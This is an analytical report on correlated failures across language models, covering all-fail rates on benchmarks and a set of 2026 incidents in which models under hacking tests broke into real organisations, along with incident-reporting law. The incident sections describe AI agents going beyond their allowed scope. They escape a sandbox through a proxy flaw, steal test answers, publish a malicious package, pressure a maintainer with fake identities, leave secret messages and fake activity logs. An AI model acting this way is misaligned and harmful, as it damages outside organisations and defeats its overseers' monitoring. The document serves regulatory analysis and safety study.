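If models are converging, old estimates of how often they fail together will be too low. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) covers 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. The researchers asked each model for unusual uses of everyday objects and gave it 100 open-ended requests from real users. They turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the distance between the embeddings of models from different providers released around the same time. On the unusual-uses task, the average distance fell from about 0.50 for the oldest models to under 0.40 for the newest. On the users' requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just over 0.32.

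Qiao and colleagues found a similar trend among 32 models from six families, using 10,000 prompts from public benchmarks. But most of those prompts have a right answer, so models would become more similar simply by answering more of them correctly.

Qiu and colleagues dispute that models are becoming more alike. They found that a sentence-by-sentence comparison was better than embeddings at matching human judgements of how similar two answers were in meaning. They then compared models from five families, released between 2024 and 2026, on 25 measures of features such as vocabulary, grammar and layout. The distance between models changed significantly on 21 measures and grew on 14 of those. Each model did become more repetitive, which could give a casual user the impression that all models were becoming the same.

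None of these studies counted mistakes, and similar wording doesn't show whether models share them. Two models can both give the wrong dose in different words, and answers with identical wording can both be right. The most relevant sign of convergence for shared faults is still Kim and colleagues' finding that more accurate models agree more often when they are wrong, though question difficulty may explain some of that agreement.

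### Why comparing pairs is not enough

A regulator who wants to know whether a failure is industry-wide needs the all-fail rate, F, which is how often all models fail on the same input. No number of comparisons between pairs of models can determine F.

Suppose models A, B and C each fail on half of all inputs and each pair fails independently, so any two fail together on a quarter of inputs. The table shows three ways this could happen over eight inputs. Each number is a count of inputs.

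| Models that fail | F = 0 | F = 1/8 | F = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| A only | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| C only | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| A and B only | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| A and C only | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B and C only | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 1 | 2 |

In every column, each model fails on four of the eight inputs, and each pair fails together on two. All three models fail together on zero, one or two inputs, depending on the column. An analyst who looked only at pairs would get identical data from all three columns and conclude that the models were unrelated.

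Suppose the developers of A and B both report a failure on the same input. In the left-hand column, C must have handled that input correctly, because the three models never all fail together. In the middle column, there is a one in two chance that C failed too. In the right-hand column, C must have failed, because A and B fail together only when C does. The regulator cannot tell from data on pairs of models, however much there is, which column applies. Finding out requires running all three models on the same inputs and recording which ones fail on each.

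### How often every model fails

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) proves this general point and then measures F directly to find out how much a customer could gain by spreading work across several models. If every model gets a question wrong, no method of choosing among their answers can help, so F limits the gain. Chen writes this rate as β, but it is not the beta factor used in reliability engineering.

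The main measurement used 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and many smaller models. Each model answered the same 330 competition mathematics problems from MATH-500. All 67 models failed the same 17 problems, which gives an F of 0.052. The 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 0.030 to 0.081, because there were so few of these shared failures.

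Chen then used only the pairwise results to estimate how often all 67 models would fail on the same problem. In the calculation, each model has a hidden score on each problem, made up of a factor shared by all the models and a part of its own, and it fails if the score is too low. Chen set the strength of the shared factor so that pairs failed together as often as real pairs did on average. The estimate was a fraction of 0.021, or about seven problems, but all 67 models actually failed on 17. A more detailed version that fitted every pair separately gave 0.023.

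The real rate was therefore about 2.5 times the prediction, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.7 to 3.4. Chen's explanation is that a small group of problems defeats every model for some common reason. Let c be the share of problems in that group, and suppose each model fails independently on a share a of the others. For m models, the all-fail rate is then

F = c + (1 − c) × aᵐ

If c is 0.05 and a is 0.2, two models fail together on 8.8 per cent of problems and ten models on almost exactly 5 per cent. As more models are added, the rate can't fall below 5 per cent, but the rate predicted by the hidden-score calculation keeps falling towards zero. The prediction should therefore be right for two models and get steadily worse for larger groups. Chen found this pattern in random subsets of the 67. The ratio of real to predicted failures rose from 1.0 for pairs to 2.5 for the whole group.

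The size of this gap depends heavily on which correlation the analyst uses. The calculation requires the correlation between the hidden scores, which is 0.78. Scoring each answer as 0 or 1 and calculating an ordinary correlation gives an average of 0.53 for these models. Using 0.53 by mistake gives a predicted F of 0.0016 and makes the real rate look 32 times too high. An earlier version of Chen's analysis contained this error. A regulator's analyst who made it with incident data would find an industry-wide cause almost everywhere.

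Results on other tasks varied widely.

| Task | Models | Questions | All models failed | F (95 per cent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 67 | 330 | 17 | 0.052 (0.030–0.081) |
| Harder competition mathematics | 67 | 298 | 13 | 0.044 (0.023–0.073) |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 5 | 0.079 (0.026–0.176) |
| Graduate science, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0 | 0 (up to 0.03) |
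| Graduate science, same source, no answer options | 18 | 79 | 10 | 0.127 (0.062–0.220) |

The two science rows show how much a question's format matters. When a question lists possible answers, some model in a large group will pick the right one by luck. When Chen removed the options and asked for a written answer, every model failed on 10 of 79 questions. A panel of five AI models graded those answers, and F ranged from 0.038 under the most lenient way of combining their verdicts to 0.241 under the strictest. Multiple-choice leaderboards, which supply most of the data on shared errors, will therefore tend to make universal failure look rarer than it is. Agents work without a list of options, so the written answers are the closer comparison for them.

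Chen's figures also give a regulator with a single report a rough estimate of how likely it is that all other models share the failure. The most accurate model failed on 54 of the 330 mathematics problems, and all 66 other models also failed on 17 of those, or nearly one in three. The failures common to all models made up 5 of the best model's 11 in programming and none of its 20 in multiple-choice science. Even on verifiable questions, the chance that a failure is universal ranges from close to zero to almost a half, depending on the task.

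For the mathematics result, Chen left out "thinking" variants, which reason at length before they answer, and the best model solved only 83.6 per cent of the problems. That is low for frontier models in 2026, so F is probably smaller for the models that people use on hard problems. The automatic grader may also have rejected some correct answers.

A faulty answer key can also make every model appear to fail. On another benchmark of more than 12,000 questions, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 that all 37 of its models answered wrongly. On some questions where nearly all the models chose the same "wrong" answer, the test was at fault. Chen kept only programming problems whose published solution passed the grader, but reports no similar check of the mathematics answers.

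### From benchmark errors to incidents

*Monoculture or Multiplicity* gives some reason to expect fewer universal failures in practice. It examined 50 models on six tasks that involve predictions about people. The models resembled each other, but they rarely all rejected the same person. Even a single model's predictions varied with the wording of the prompt. Companies that build products on the same model write different instructions for it, so a fault that appears in one product may not appear in another.

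A high rate of agreement between models is evidence of a shared failure only where the models are wrong. In Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation, 20 firms each picked a model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 per cent if the firms had ranked people at random. This seems to suggest shared failures, but some applicants are unsuitable for the job, and good models should agree about them.

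The larger problem is that benchmark errors differ from safety incidents. A wrong answer in mathematics usually means the model lacks some ability, whereas in many incidents the model can do the task but does something it should not along the way. Better training reduces wrong answers but may leave harmful behaviour unchanged or make it worse, so the link between accuracy and shared mistakes may not hold for harmful behaviour. Tieman and Markou likewise leave agents that use tools to later work.

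The limited evidence on harmful behaviour suggests lower rates. F was zero at the middle levels of the *APort Vault* payment benchmark. The same agents failed together far more often when their own instructions told them to comply, so a rate measured under one set of instructions may not hold under another.

Incident reports are also less complete than benchmark results, for which every model is given every question and a grader records each result. A regulator can reasonably treat the benchmark results as grounds for asking other developers to check for a reported failure, but neither Kim and colleagues' 60 per cent nor Chen's 0.052 is the probability that those developers will find the failure.

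## The 2026 cybersecurity testing incidents

An analyst tracing a shared cause across real incidents has to piece together accounts that different companies publish at different times. In the best-documented example, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta broke into real organisations' computer systems between January and July 2026, while developers or outside testers were measuring how well the models could hack. Several of the break-ins resulted from the same fault at one supplier, but others that looked similar had different causes.

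Most of the tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. Developers run these exercises before a release to learn how much damage the model could do if misused. They switch off the filters that normally block hacking, because those would hide what the model can do. All four developers used a security firm called Irregular to run some of their tests.

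The incidents became public in a very different order from the one in which they happened.

| Developer and model | When it happened | How the developer found out | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | Its own search, in August | September |
| Anthropic: Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model | April or later | Its own search, on July 24 | July 30 |
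| Google: Gemini | May | From Irregular, at the end of July | September 18 |
| Meta: Muse Spark 1.1 | Early July | From Irregular, in late July | August 5 |
| OpenAI: a model in Irregular's tests | Not disclosed | From Irregular, on July 29 | August 4 |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype, at Hugging Face | July | Its security team noticed unusual activity | July 21 |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in a UK government test | July 25 to 28 | From the UK AI Security Institute, which told OpenAI on August 3 | August 4 |

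Models had been reaching the internet from Irregular's test environment since at least January, but a regulator who read the disclosures as they appeared would have thought the incidents began in July, with an escape from OpenAI's sandbox.

### An escape at OpenAI

On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Hugging Face had reported an attack by an AI agent the week before. OpenAI had been using its own sandbox to test GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability.

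The sandbox had no direct internet access, only a proxy that fetched software packages for the models. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw in the proxy and moved through OpenAI's research environment to a machine with internet access. They then guessed that Hugging Face might store the answers to the test. They used stolen credentials and more unknown flaws to break in, and took the answers from its production database.

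At this point OpenAI's disclosure was the only one, and it pointed to a problem at OpenAI, in its models, its sandbox or both. The proxy was the part most likely to concern other developers, because it was another company's product and anyone who used it might have the same hole in their sandbox. OpenAI did not name the product, Artifactory, until July 28. Withholding a name while the vendor prepares a patch is normal in software security, but it meant that for a week other developers couldn't tell from the post whether they were exposed.

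### How one search led to another

OpenAI's post prompted Anthropic to look for similar behaviour by its own models. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began this search on July 23 and stopped all its hacking tests that day. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and by the next day it had found three incidents, all in Irregular's environment.

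In the most damaging incident, Irregular had given the fictional target company a name that matched a real company's web domain. Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it instead. It did this in four runs, collecting credentials and getting into a database with several hundred rows of real data.

In its scenario, Mythos 5 found instructions for a company's new developers to install a software package that did not exist. It wrote a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

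The internal research model also failed to reach its target. It scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

The prompts had told all three models that they had no internet access, but they did. Anthropic blamed this on a misunderstanding with Irregular. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on July 27. Neither of the two organisations it reached had noticed the intrusion.

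Irregular could now check its other customers' tests for the same problem, which no single developer could do. It told OpenAI about an incident on July 29. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) puts Google's notification at the end of July. So when Anthropic published its account on July 30, Irregular already knew that at least two developers had been affected. The public also knew of problems at two developers, but those problems looked unrelated.

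The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warned soon afterwards that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". That was correct on the public evidence. OpenAI's models had escaped through an unknown flaw, while Anthropic's had used a connection that somebody had left open, so fixing one environment would not have fixed the other. The firm also noted that both accounts were largely self-reported, and that in each case the company responsible for the harm held the main evidence. The public evidence did not show the connection between Anthropic's incidents and those at Irregular's other customers.

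A regulator who had read only Anthropic's post could have found that connection more easily than one who had read only OpenAI's. Anthropic had named Irregular as a supplier, so the regulator could have asked Irregular who else had used the same environment. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident did not point to the Irregular cases. A regulator relying on it would have checked the sandboxes of developers that used Artifactory, which was worth doing but would not have revealed the fault at Irregular.

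### One supplier, several developers

On August 4, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models had attacked a real website during Irregular's tests. The site's domain matched the name of the fictional target. The model exploited a basic security weakness, then found and used credentials for operating the site. OpenAI did not name the model or give the date of the run, but it said Irregular had told it about related incidents at other labs.

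Meta disclosed an incident a day later. Reuters' *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) quotes Meta's statement that the model had exploited a weakness "in a manner similar to previously reported instances with other companies". EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) adds that the model, a pre-release version of Muse Spark 1.1, had changed a website's database in early July.

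By August 7 there was little doubt that a fault at one supplier had affected all these developers. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) quotes an Irregular spokesperson calling the Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". Readers could have inferred this from Meta's statement alone, because Meta blamed Irregular and compared its case with the others. The first developer to report has no earlier reports to compare its incident with, so its report is the most likely to make a shared fault look specific to one developer.

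Combining the disclosures without separating their causes could also make one supplier's fault look like repeated failures across the industry. In a letter to Meta on August 7, the US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) described "an alarming pattern of malicious behavior" and wrote that models had got online from multiple test environments that were meant to be closed. That was true of OpenAI's own sandbox, but the other developers' models had used access that one firm had left open. Blunt Rochester did ask Meta exactly what the misconfiguration was and whether the test's design had encouraged the behaviour, and answers would have helped to separate the causes.

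Incident counts can mislead in the same way. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, numbered Anthropic's three incidents separately, as its *Incident 1628* explains, and listed Meta's as incident 1649. Separate entries make sense in a catalogue of harms, because different organisations were harmed, but an analyst who treated the four entries as independent failures would count one faulty test environment four times.

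### Two faults at Irregular

*Addressing Recent Incidents*, which Irregular published in August, traces the problem to a single exercise in which the model helps a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Irregular had checked that the company's invented name was not in use, but missed a little-known real domain. The claim that there was only one exercise seems to contradict Anthropic's earlier statement that its three incidents came from three different scenarios.

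The two accounts are consistent if Irregular made two mistakes, leaving internet access open and choosing a real company's name. The matching name explains why Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's model attacked a particular company, but not the malicious package or the scan of 9,000 targets. Under the same-fix test, closing the internet connection would have prevented every incident in Irregular's environment, while changing the name would have prevented only some of them. A regulator who accepted the single-exercise account might have told developers to check only one test.

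Both mistakes were hard to notice because they rarely led to an attack. Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic found six affected runs in its July review, or about one in 23,500 of those it examined. A developer could run thousands of tests in the open environment and see nothing wrong. Checking the logs was little help, because a hacking test produces a lot of suspicious activity even when it goes as planned.

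It's less clear why the connection was open. EconoTimes reports that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that the firm had not configured the isolation controls, and mentioned time pressure. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said that Irregular and the labs had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, and that such tests typically have internet access. If the cause was Irregular's configuration, only its customers were at risk, and Irregular has removed the risk by cutting off internet access entirely, according to Semafor. If the cause was that developers and testers had not agreed on whether a test should be online, the same failure could happen with any testing firm.

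### Whether Google's case was the same fault

Google confirmed on September 18 that a Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, during tests that Irregular was running. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) reports that Google confirmed the break-ins after an inquiry from The Wall Street Journal. Google had known about them for about seven weeks and had decided that they did not require public disclosure.

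The evidence that this was the same fault is good. Irregular told The Wall Street Journal that the model had internet access by mistake. The fictional company again had the same name as a real one. Irregular's spokesperson confirmed to Sabin that the same security issues had led to the other labs' incidents.

But much of this evidence comes from Irregular, and a name that matches one real company's does not obviously explain how a model reached three companies. In one break-in, the model guessed passwords until it got in. In the other two, it found credentials in a public repository and used them to enter other protected systems. In August, Irregular described a model that strayed to a site with a similar name and found publicly posted credentials. That may have been Gemini, though Irregular did not name the developer. The most reasonable conclusion is that all three of Google's cases involved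 the open connection and at least one also involved the matching name.

Google's silence also shows how the public record can seem complete when it isn't. In early August, Irregular refused to tell Martin whether any other customers were affected. Later that month, Irregular began its own account by saying it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", but further down it referred only to "some of the relevant parties". Anyone who had read everything available at the end of August would have concluded that the fault had affected three developers, although Irregular and Google knew of a fourth.

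Google's case would have seemed reassuring to someone who had read about no others. In that account, a supplier made a mistake and the model stopped as soon as it realised that the companies were real. Anthropic gave a similar account of its internal research model in July, but by September it had reason to doubt that account.

### How Anthropic changed its reading

In July, Anthropic considered its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a model through a test. On this reading, the models behaved more or less reasonably given their incorrect instructions. They had been sent to attack a target in a simulation and believed that whatever they found was part of it. Anthropic based this view mainly on the models' written reasoning, which often described the real internet as simulated.

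In September, Anthropic withdrew that reading and said it should not have inferred Claude's beliefs from what Claude said they were. It now saw two forms of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing the task. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even if this could cause harm.

The change came partly from experiments on the original runs. Anthropic's researchers restarted a model from a point in the record, altered the evidence it saw and watched what it did. When they made it clearer to Mythos 5 that it was on the real internet, the model more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but its behaviour hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence from the run without the rest of it, and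 these copies were much more likely to recognise that the systems were real. This suggests that Mythos 5 could interpret the evidence correctly, but that something about being in the middle of the task distorted its judgement.

The results for the other two models were different. Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission to attack. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it attacked significantly less often. The internal research model, which had stopped by itself in the original run, kept attacking in most of the repeated runs, so its original restraint may have been luck. This result weakens Anthropic's tentative suggestion in July that more advanced models respond more appropriately, and is a reason not to read much into the report that Gemini stopped.

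The number of incidents had also changed. While collecting records for METR, an independent evaluator that has agreed to investigate, Anthropic found a set of runs that its July search had missed. One contained the January incident, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as severe. If somebody had noticed the January run at the time and told Irregular, the firm could have closed the connection before Gemini's break-ins in May and Meta's in July.

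Anthropic also searched its training for the origin of the biased reasoning but found no single root cause. Examples appeared during reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the training tasks were not directly rewarding this reasoning. The behaviour is less common in newer production models, and Anthropic thinks changes to its training are the reason. It found that adding more alignment training reduced the behaviour.

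This is mild evidence against the simplest explanation for an industry-wide failure, which is that rewarding agents for finishing tasks teaches them to explain away inconvenient facts. But the evidence covers only Anthropic's training and only biased reasoning. Such rewards may still have produced the recklessness, the trait that most resembles what OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face.

In August, OpenAI said its model attacked a real website because it mistook the site for part of the simulation. Anthropic gave the same explanation in July and later abandoned it after closer study. OpenAI may still be right about its own model, but its explanation needs the same kind of testing. A regulator who had read only Anthropic's September assessment could easily have concluded that the problem was specific to Claude, while one who had also read the other developers' accounts would have had reason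 to re-examine them.

Irregular argues that the incident with the matching name shows nothing notable about any particular model, because the real site was so poorly protected that most frontier models could have broken into it. That is a good argument about ability, but it doesn't settle whether some models were more willing than others to attack a site outside the exercise. Irregular itself says that models stayed inside the simulation in the vast majority of runs.

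### A test with internet access by design

The UK AI Security Institute's incident offers a better comparison between models, because the institute gave seven of them the same challenge. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran the challenge 122 times, using an existing simulated network and a new one. It allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

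In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created several fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. The institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28 and stopped the tests within about an hour.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
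|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about one run in five, compared with one in 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the behaviour was far more common in Mythos 5 but not unique to it. The comparison is less controlled than a benchmark because in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going out of bounds. If Mythos 5 received more of those prompts than the other models did, the figures exaggerate the difference. In some runs the agent misbehaved even with the instructions it needed, so the prompts were not the only cause.

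The runs also influenced each other. One agent left public messages on GitHub, the code-sharing site, offering to collaborate with other agents on the challenge and explaining how to use accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used what it had left. OpenAI adds that GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub access token that another lab's agent, presumably Mythos 5, had left in public. Part of OpenAI's incident therefore resulted from a failure by a competitor's model. If two developers reported misuse of the same token, an analyst could mistake this for a common-mode failure when one failure had led to the other.

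The institute's case is easy to confuse with Irregular's because both involved hacking tests, live internet access and some of the same models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* distinguishes them because Irregular's connection was open by mistake and the institute's was open on purpose. Correcting Irregular's settings would not have changed the institute's test. A clear statement of which real systems were off limits might have helped in both cases. Anthropic's prompts did not limit where Claude could look for the flag. The institute's prompt named some systems as out of scope but did not explain which uses of the internet were allowed.

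Someone who read only OpenAI's account of the institute's test would have learned the details of just two of the 19 actions, and that the other 17 came from an unnamed lab's models. The institute could see all 19 because it had run the models itself. Irregular was in the same position. In both cases, the tester could see how many companies' models were involved before any of the developers could.

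### Which causes were shared

The answer differs for trigger, containment and behaviour.

Containment is the clearest of the three. Irregular's open connection affected four developers. OpenAI's own sandbox failed separately, although the flaw in Artifactory may have put other users of that product at risk. The UK institute had chosen to allow internet access, so no barrier failed there.

The common trigger across the different test environments may be a task that is impossible, or seems so to the agent. Opus 4.7 and Anthropic's internal research model looked elsewhere after they could not reach their intended targets. The January model attacked outsiders after it could not abort. In the institute's test, some agents wrongly believed that there was no solution within the rules. Anthropic admits that it had never tested a hacking exercise that combined mixed signals about realism with a task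 that had no permitted solution. But it's unclear whether the models from OpenAI, Google and Meta were stuck when they attacked real sites in Irregular's tests. The matching name is better established as a trigger, at least for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

The hardest question is still how widely the behaviour is shared. The fault at Irregular cannot be the whole explanation, because models also went out of bounds at Hugging Face and in the institute's test. ABC News also reports that an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal for health statistics on June 18. Models from at least two developers therefore went beyond their tasks in environments that Irregular had nothing to do with. The public accounts don't show whether this came from a training method that both developers use or whether each developer produced it in its own way.

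In the table, "shared" means there is good evidence of the same cause in incidents at more than one developer, and "specific" means the evidence points mainly to one model or developer.

| Incident | Trigger | Containment | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early Opus 4.6 | Unknown: it could not abort its task | Shared: Irregular's open connection | Unknown: Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment |
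| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | Shared: the matching name | Shared: Irregular's open connection | Unknown: it assumed that it had permission |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Unknown: other developers may have run the same scenario | Shared: Irregular's open connection | Specific: Anthropic found it an outlier among its models |
| Anthropic, internal research model | Unknown: it could not reach its target | Shared: Irregular's open connection | Unknown: it stopped once but usually carried on in repeats |
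| Google, Gemini | Shared: the matching name, in at least one case | Shared: Irregular's open connection | Unknown: it reportedly stopped |
| Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | Unknown: only Irregular's account links it to the matching name | Shared: Irregular's open connection | Unknown |
| OpenAI, Irregular's test | Shared: the matching name | Shared: Irregular's open connection | Unknown: OpenAI says the model mistook the site for part of the test |
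| OpenAI, Hugging Face | Specific: the models wanted the answers to an internal test | Specific: OpenAI's own sandbox, though the Artifactory flaw could affect others | Unknown |
| UK institute, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Unknown: some runs had faulty prompts | Shared: the institute gave every model internet access | Specific: mostly Mythos 5 |

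## How one developer's filings can mislead a regulator

The reporting laws of California, New York, Illinois and the European Union each cover several frontier developers, so a regulator in any of these places could compare one company's reports with another's. But a regulator can still end up with information about only one developer, because most incidents are not serious enough to require a report, some notices go only to the victim, and investigators usually pursue one company at a time.

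### What developers have to report

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws with incident reporting, the RAISE Act and SB 315 respectively (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), all three laws define a critical safety incident identically. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) lists the four categories in California's definition. One concerns a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, because anyone who has them can run the model.

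| What happened | What else the definition requires |
|---|---|
| Someone accessed, changed or stole a model's weights without permission | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk came about | Actual harm, from a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage |
| The developer lost control of a model | Death or bodily injury |
| A model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring | No harm, but the incident must show a materially higher catastrophic risk and must not come from a test designed to elicit the deception |

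Reporting deadlines don't guarantee that reports arrive in the order the incidents happened. In California, a developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident presents an imminent threat, the developer must tell law enforcement within 24 hours, according to a California Assembly bill analysis. New York's deadline is 72 hours, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Anthropic found its January incident only in August, so even a prompt report would have come about seven months after the incident.

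The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious damage to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Developers can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. The code requires a first report within two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm.

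Property damage can therefore count in the EU without reaching a billion dollars. A break-in below California's threshold might be reportable in the EU, although it's less clear how the duty applies to an unreleased prototype. Two regulators overseeing the same developers could receive different sets of reports and reach different conclusions about how widespread a problem is.

### Why the Hugging Face attack fell below California's threshold

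On August 10, three weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, California legislators held a hearing on AI and cybersecurity, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, acknowledged that the state knew about the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta from voluntary public disclosures. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the privacy committee's chair, later asked him whether the office's portal had received any reports. Snow gave no number but said that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

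The attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so only the deception category could have applied. In July, Arnold and Llerena found each of that category's conditions uncertain. OpenAI's models got around their restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, which might count as deceiving the developer or as using every available means to solve the task.

The law exempts only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but Arnold and Llerena point out that OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking ability. They consider the requirement of a materially higher catastrophic risk the hardest to meet, because a break-in that hurt nobody falls far short of mass injury. They conclude that the law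 "arguably" did not require a report, a less definite answer than Snow's.

More evidence of deception emerged after the hearing. In late August, METR's investigation found that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs, as Mission Local reports. Faking logs is much closer to subverting a developer's monitoring than anything OpenAI had described in July. Arnold and Llerena had warned about this problem with the definition. Often nobody can tell whether an incident involved deception until someone investigates, but a report is supposed to supply the information that would justify an investigation.

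SB 53 also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Kyla Guru, who manages cyber threat policy at Anthropic, told the hearing that one model in Anthropic's incidents was not a frontier model, and asked whether the threshold should be lower. A smaller model can use an open internet connection as easily as a large one, so the threshold could exclude some incidents caused by a faulty test environment.

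The state has reasons for keeping the threshold high. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every security problem at AI companies. The office would have trouble finding the important reports if it received one for every odd result in a hacking test. Gailmard and colleagues favour starting with severe, well-defined events for similar reasons.

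But a high threshold also makes it more likely that only one developer will report a shared fault. Suppose five developers share a fault, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance in any year of an incident serious enough to report. At least one developer would report in 41 per cent of years, and exactly one would report in 33 per cent. So in about four out of five years when the regulator hears about the fault, it would hear from a single developer. If a lower threshold raised each developer's chance to 50 per cent, the regulator would hear from a single developer in only about one in six such years.

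### Proposals to widen the definition

On September 18, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to California's AI safety laws. In *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), he asked for advice on extending the definition of a critical safety incident to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently reported. The state published its recommendations on November 18. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises them as expanded incident reporting, independent testing throughout a model's development, and a power to order dangerous models shut down in an emergency.

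These changes need legislation. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after taking office in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). In August, OpenAI also asked for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). SB 53 has already inspired the New York and Illinois frameworks (Ziosi, *Trust but Verify*, 2026), so California's choices will probably influence other governments.

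Arnold and Llerena would go further than removing the requirement of harm. They would require developers to report incidents likely to change the government's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security measures. This rule would have covered the Hugging Face attack and probably the break-ins during Irregular's tests. But developers would still have to judge what counts as unexpected, and vague duties can discourage reporting. In response, Arnold and Llerena would keep the initial report short and let an agency refine the rules over time.

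A wider definition would bring in more reports, but it would not make any single report more informative about other companies. If Anthropic had filed its July account under a broader law, California would have learned about three break-ins but would still not have known that Google had a similar problem.

### How a government comes to see one company

Australia learned of one incident because it was the victim. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that on June 18 an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Portal, which holds figures on the country's public health insurance, and accessed public and non-public files. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on September 10. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI's review found no evidence that the model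 had reached individual patients' records.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public about two weeks later. He said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed at that stage (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). Albanese described the hack in a speech to the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, 2026). Three other government systems were potentially compromised. Some of the delay may have been on the Australian side, as *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and texts that revealed delays and worries in Canberra.

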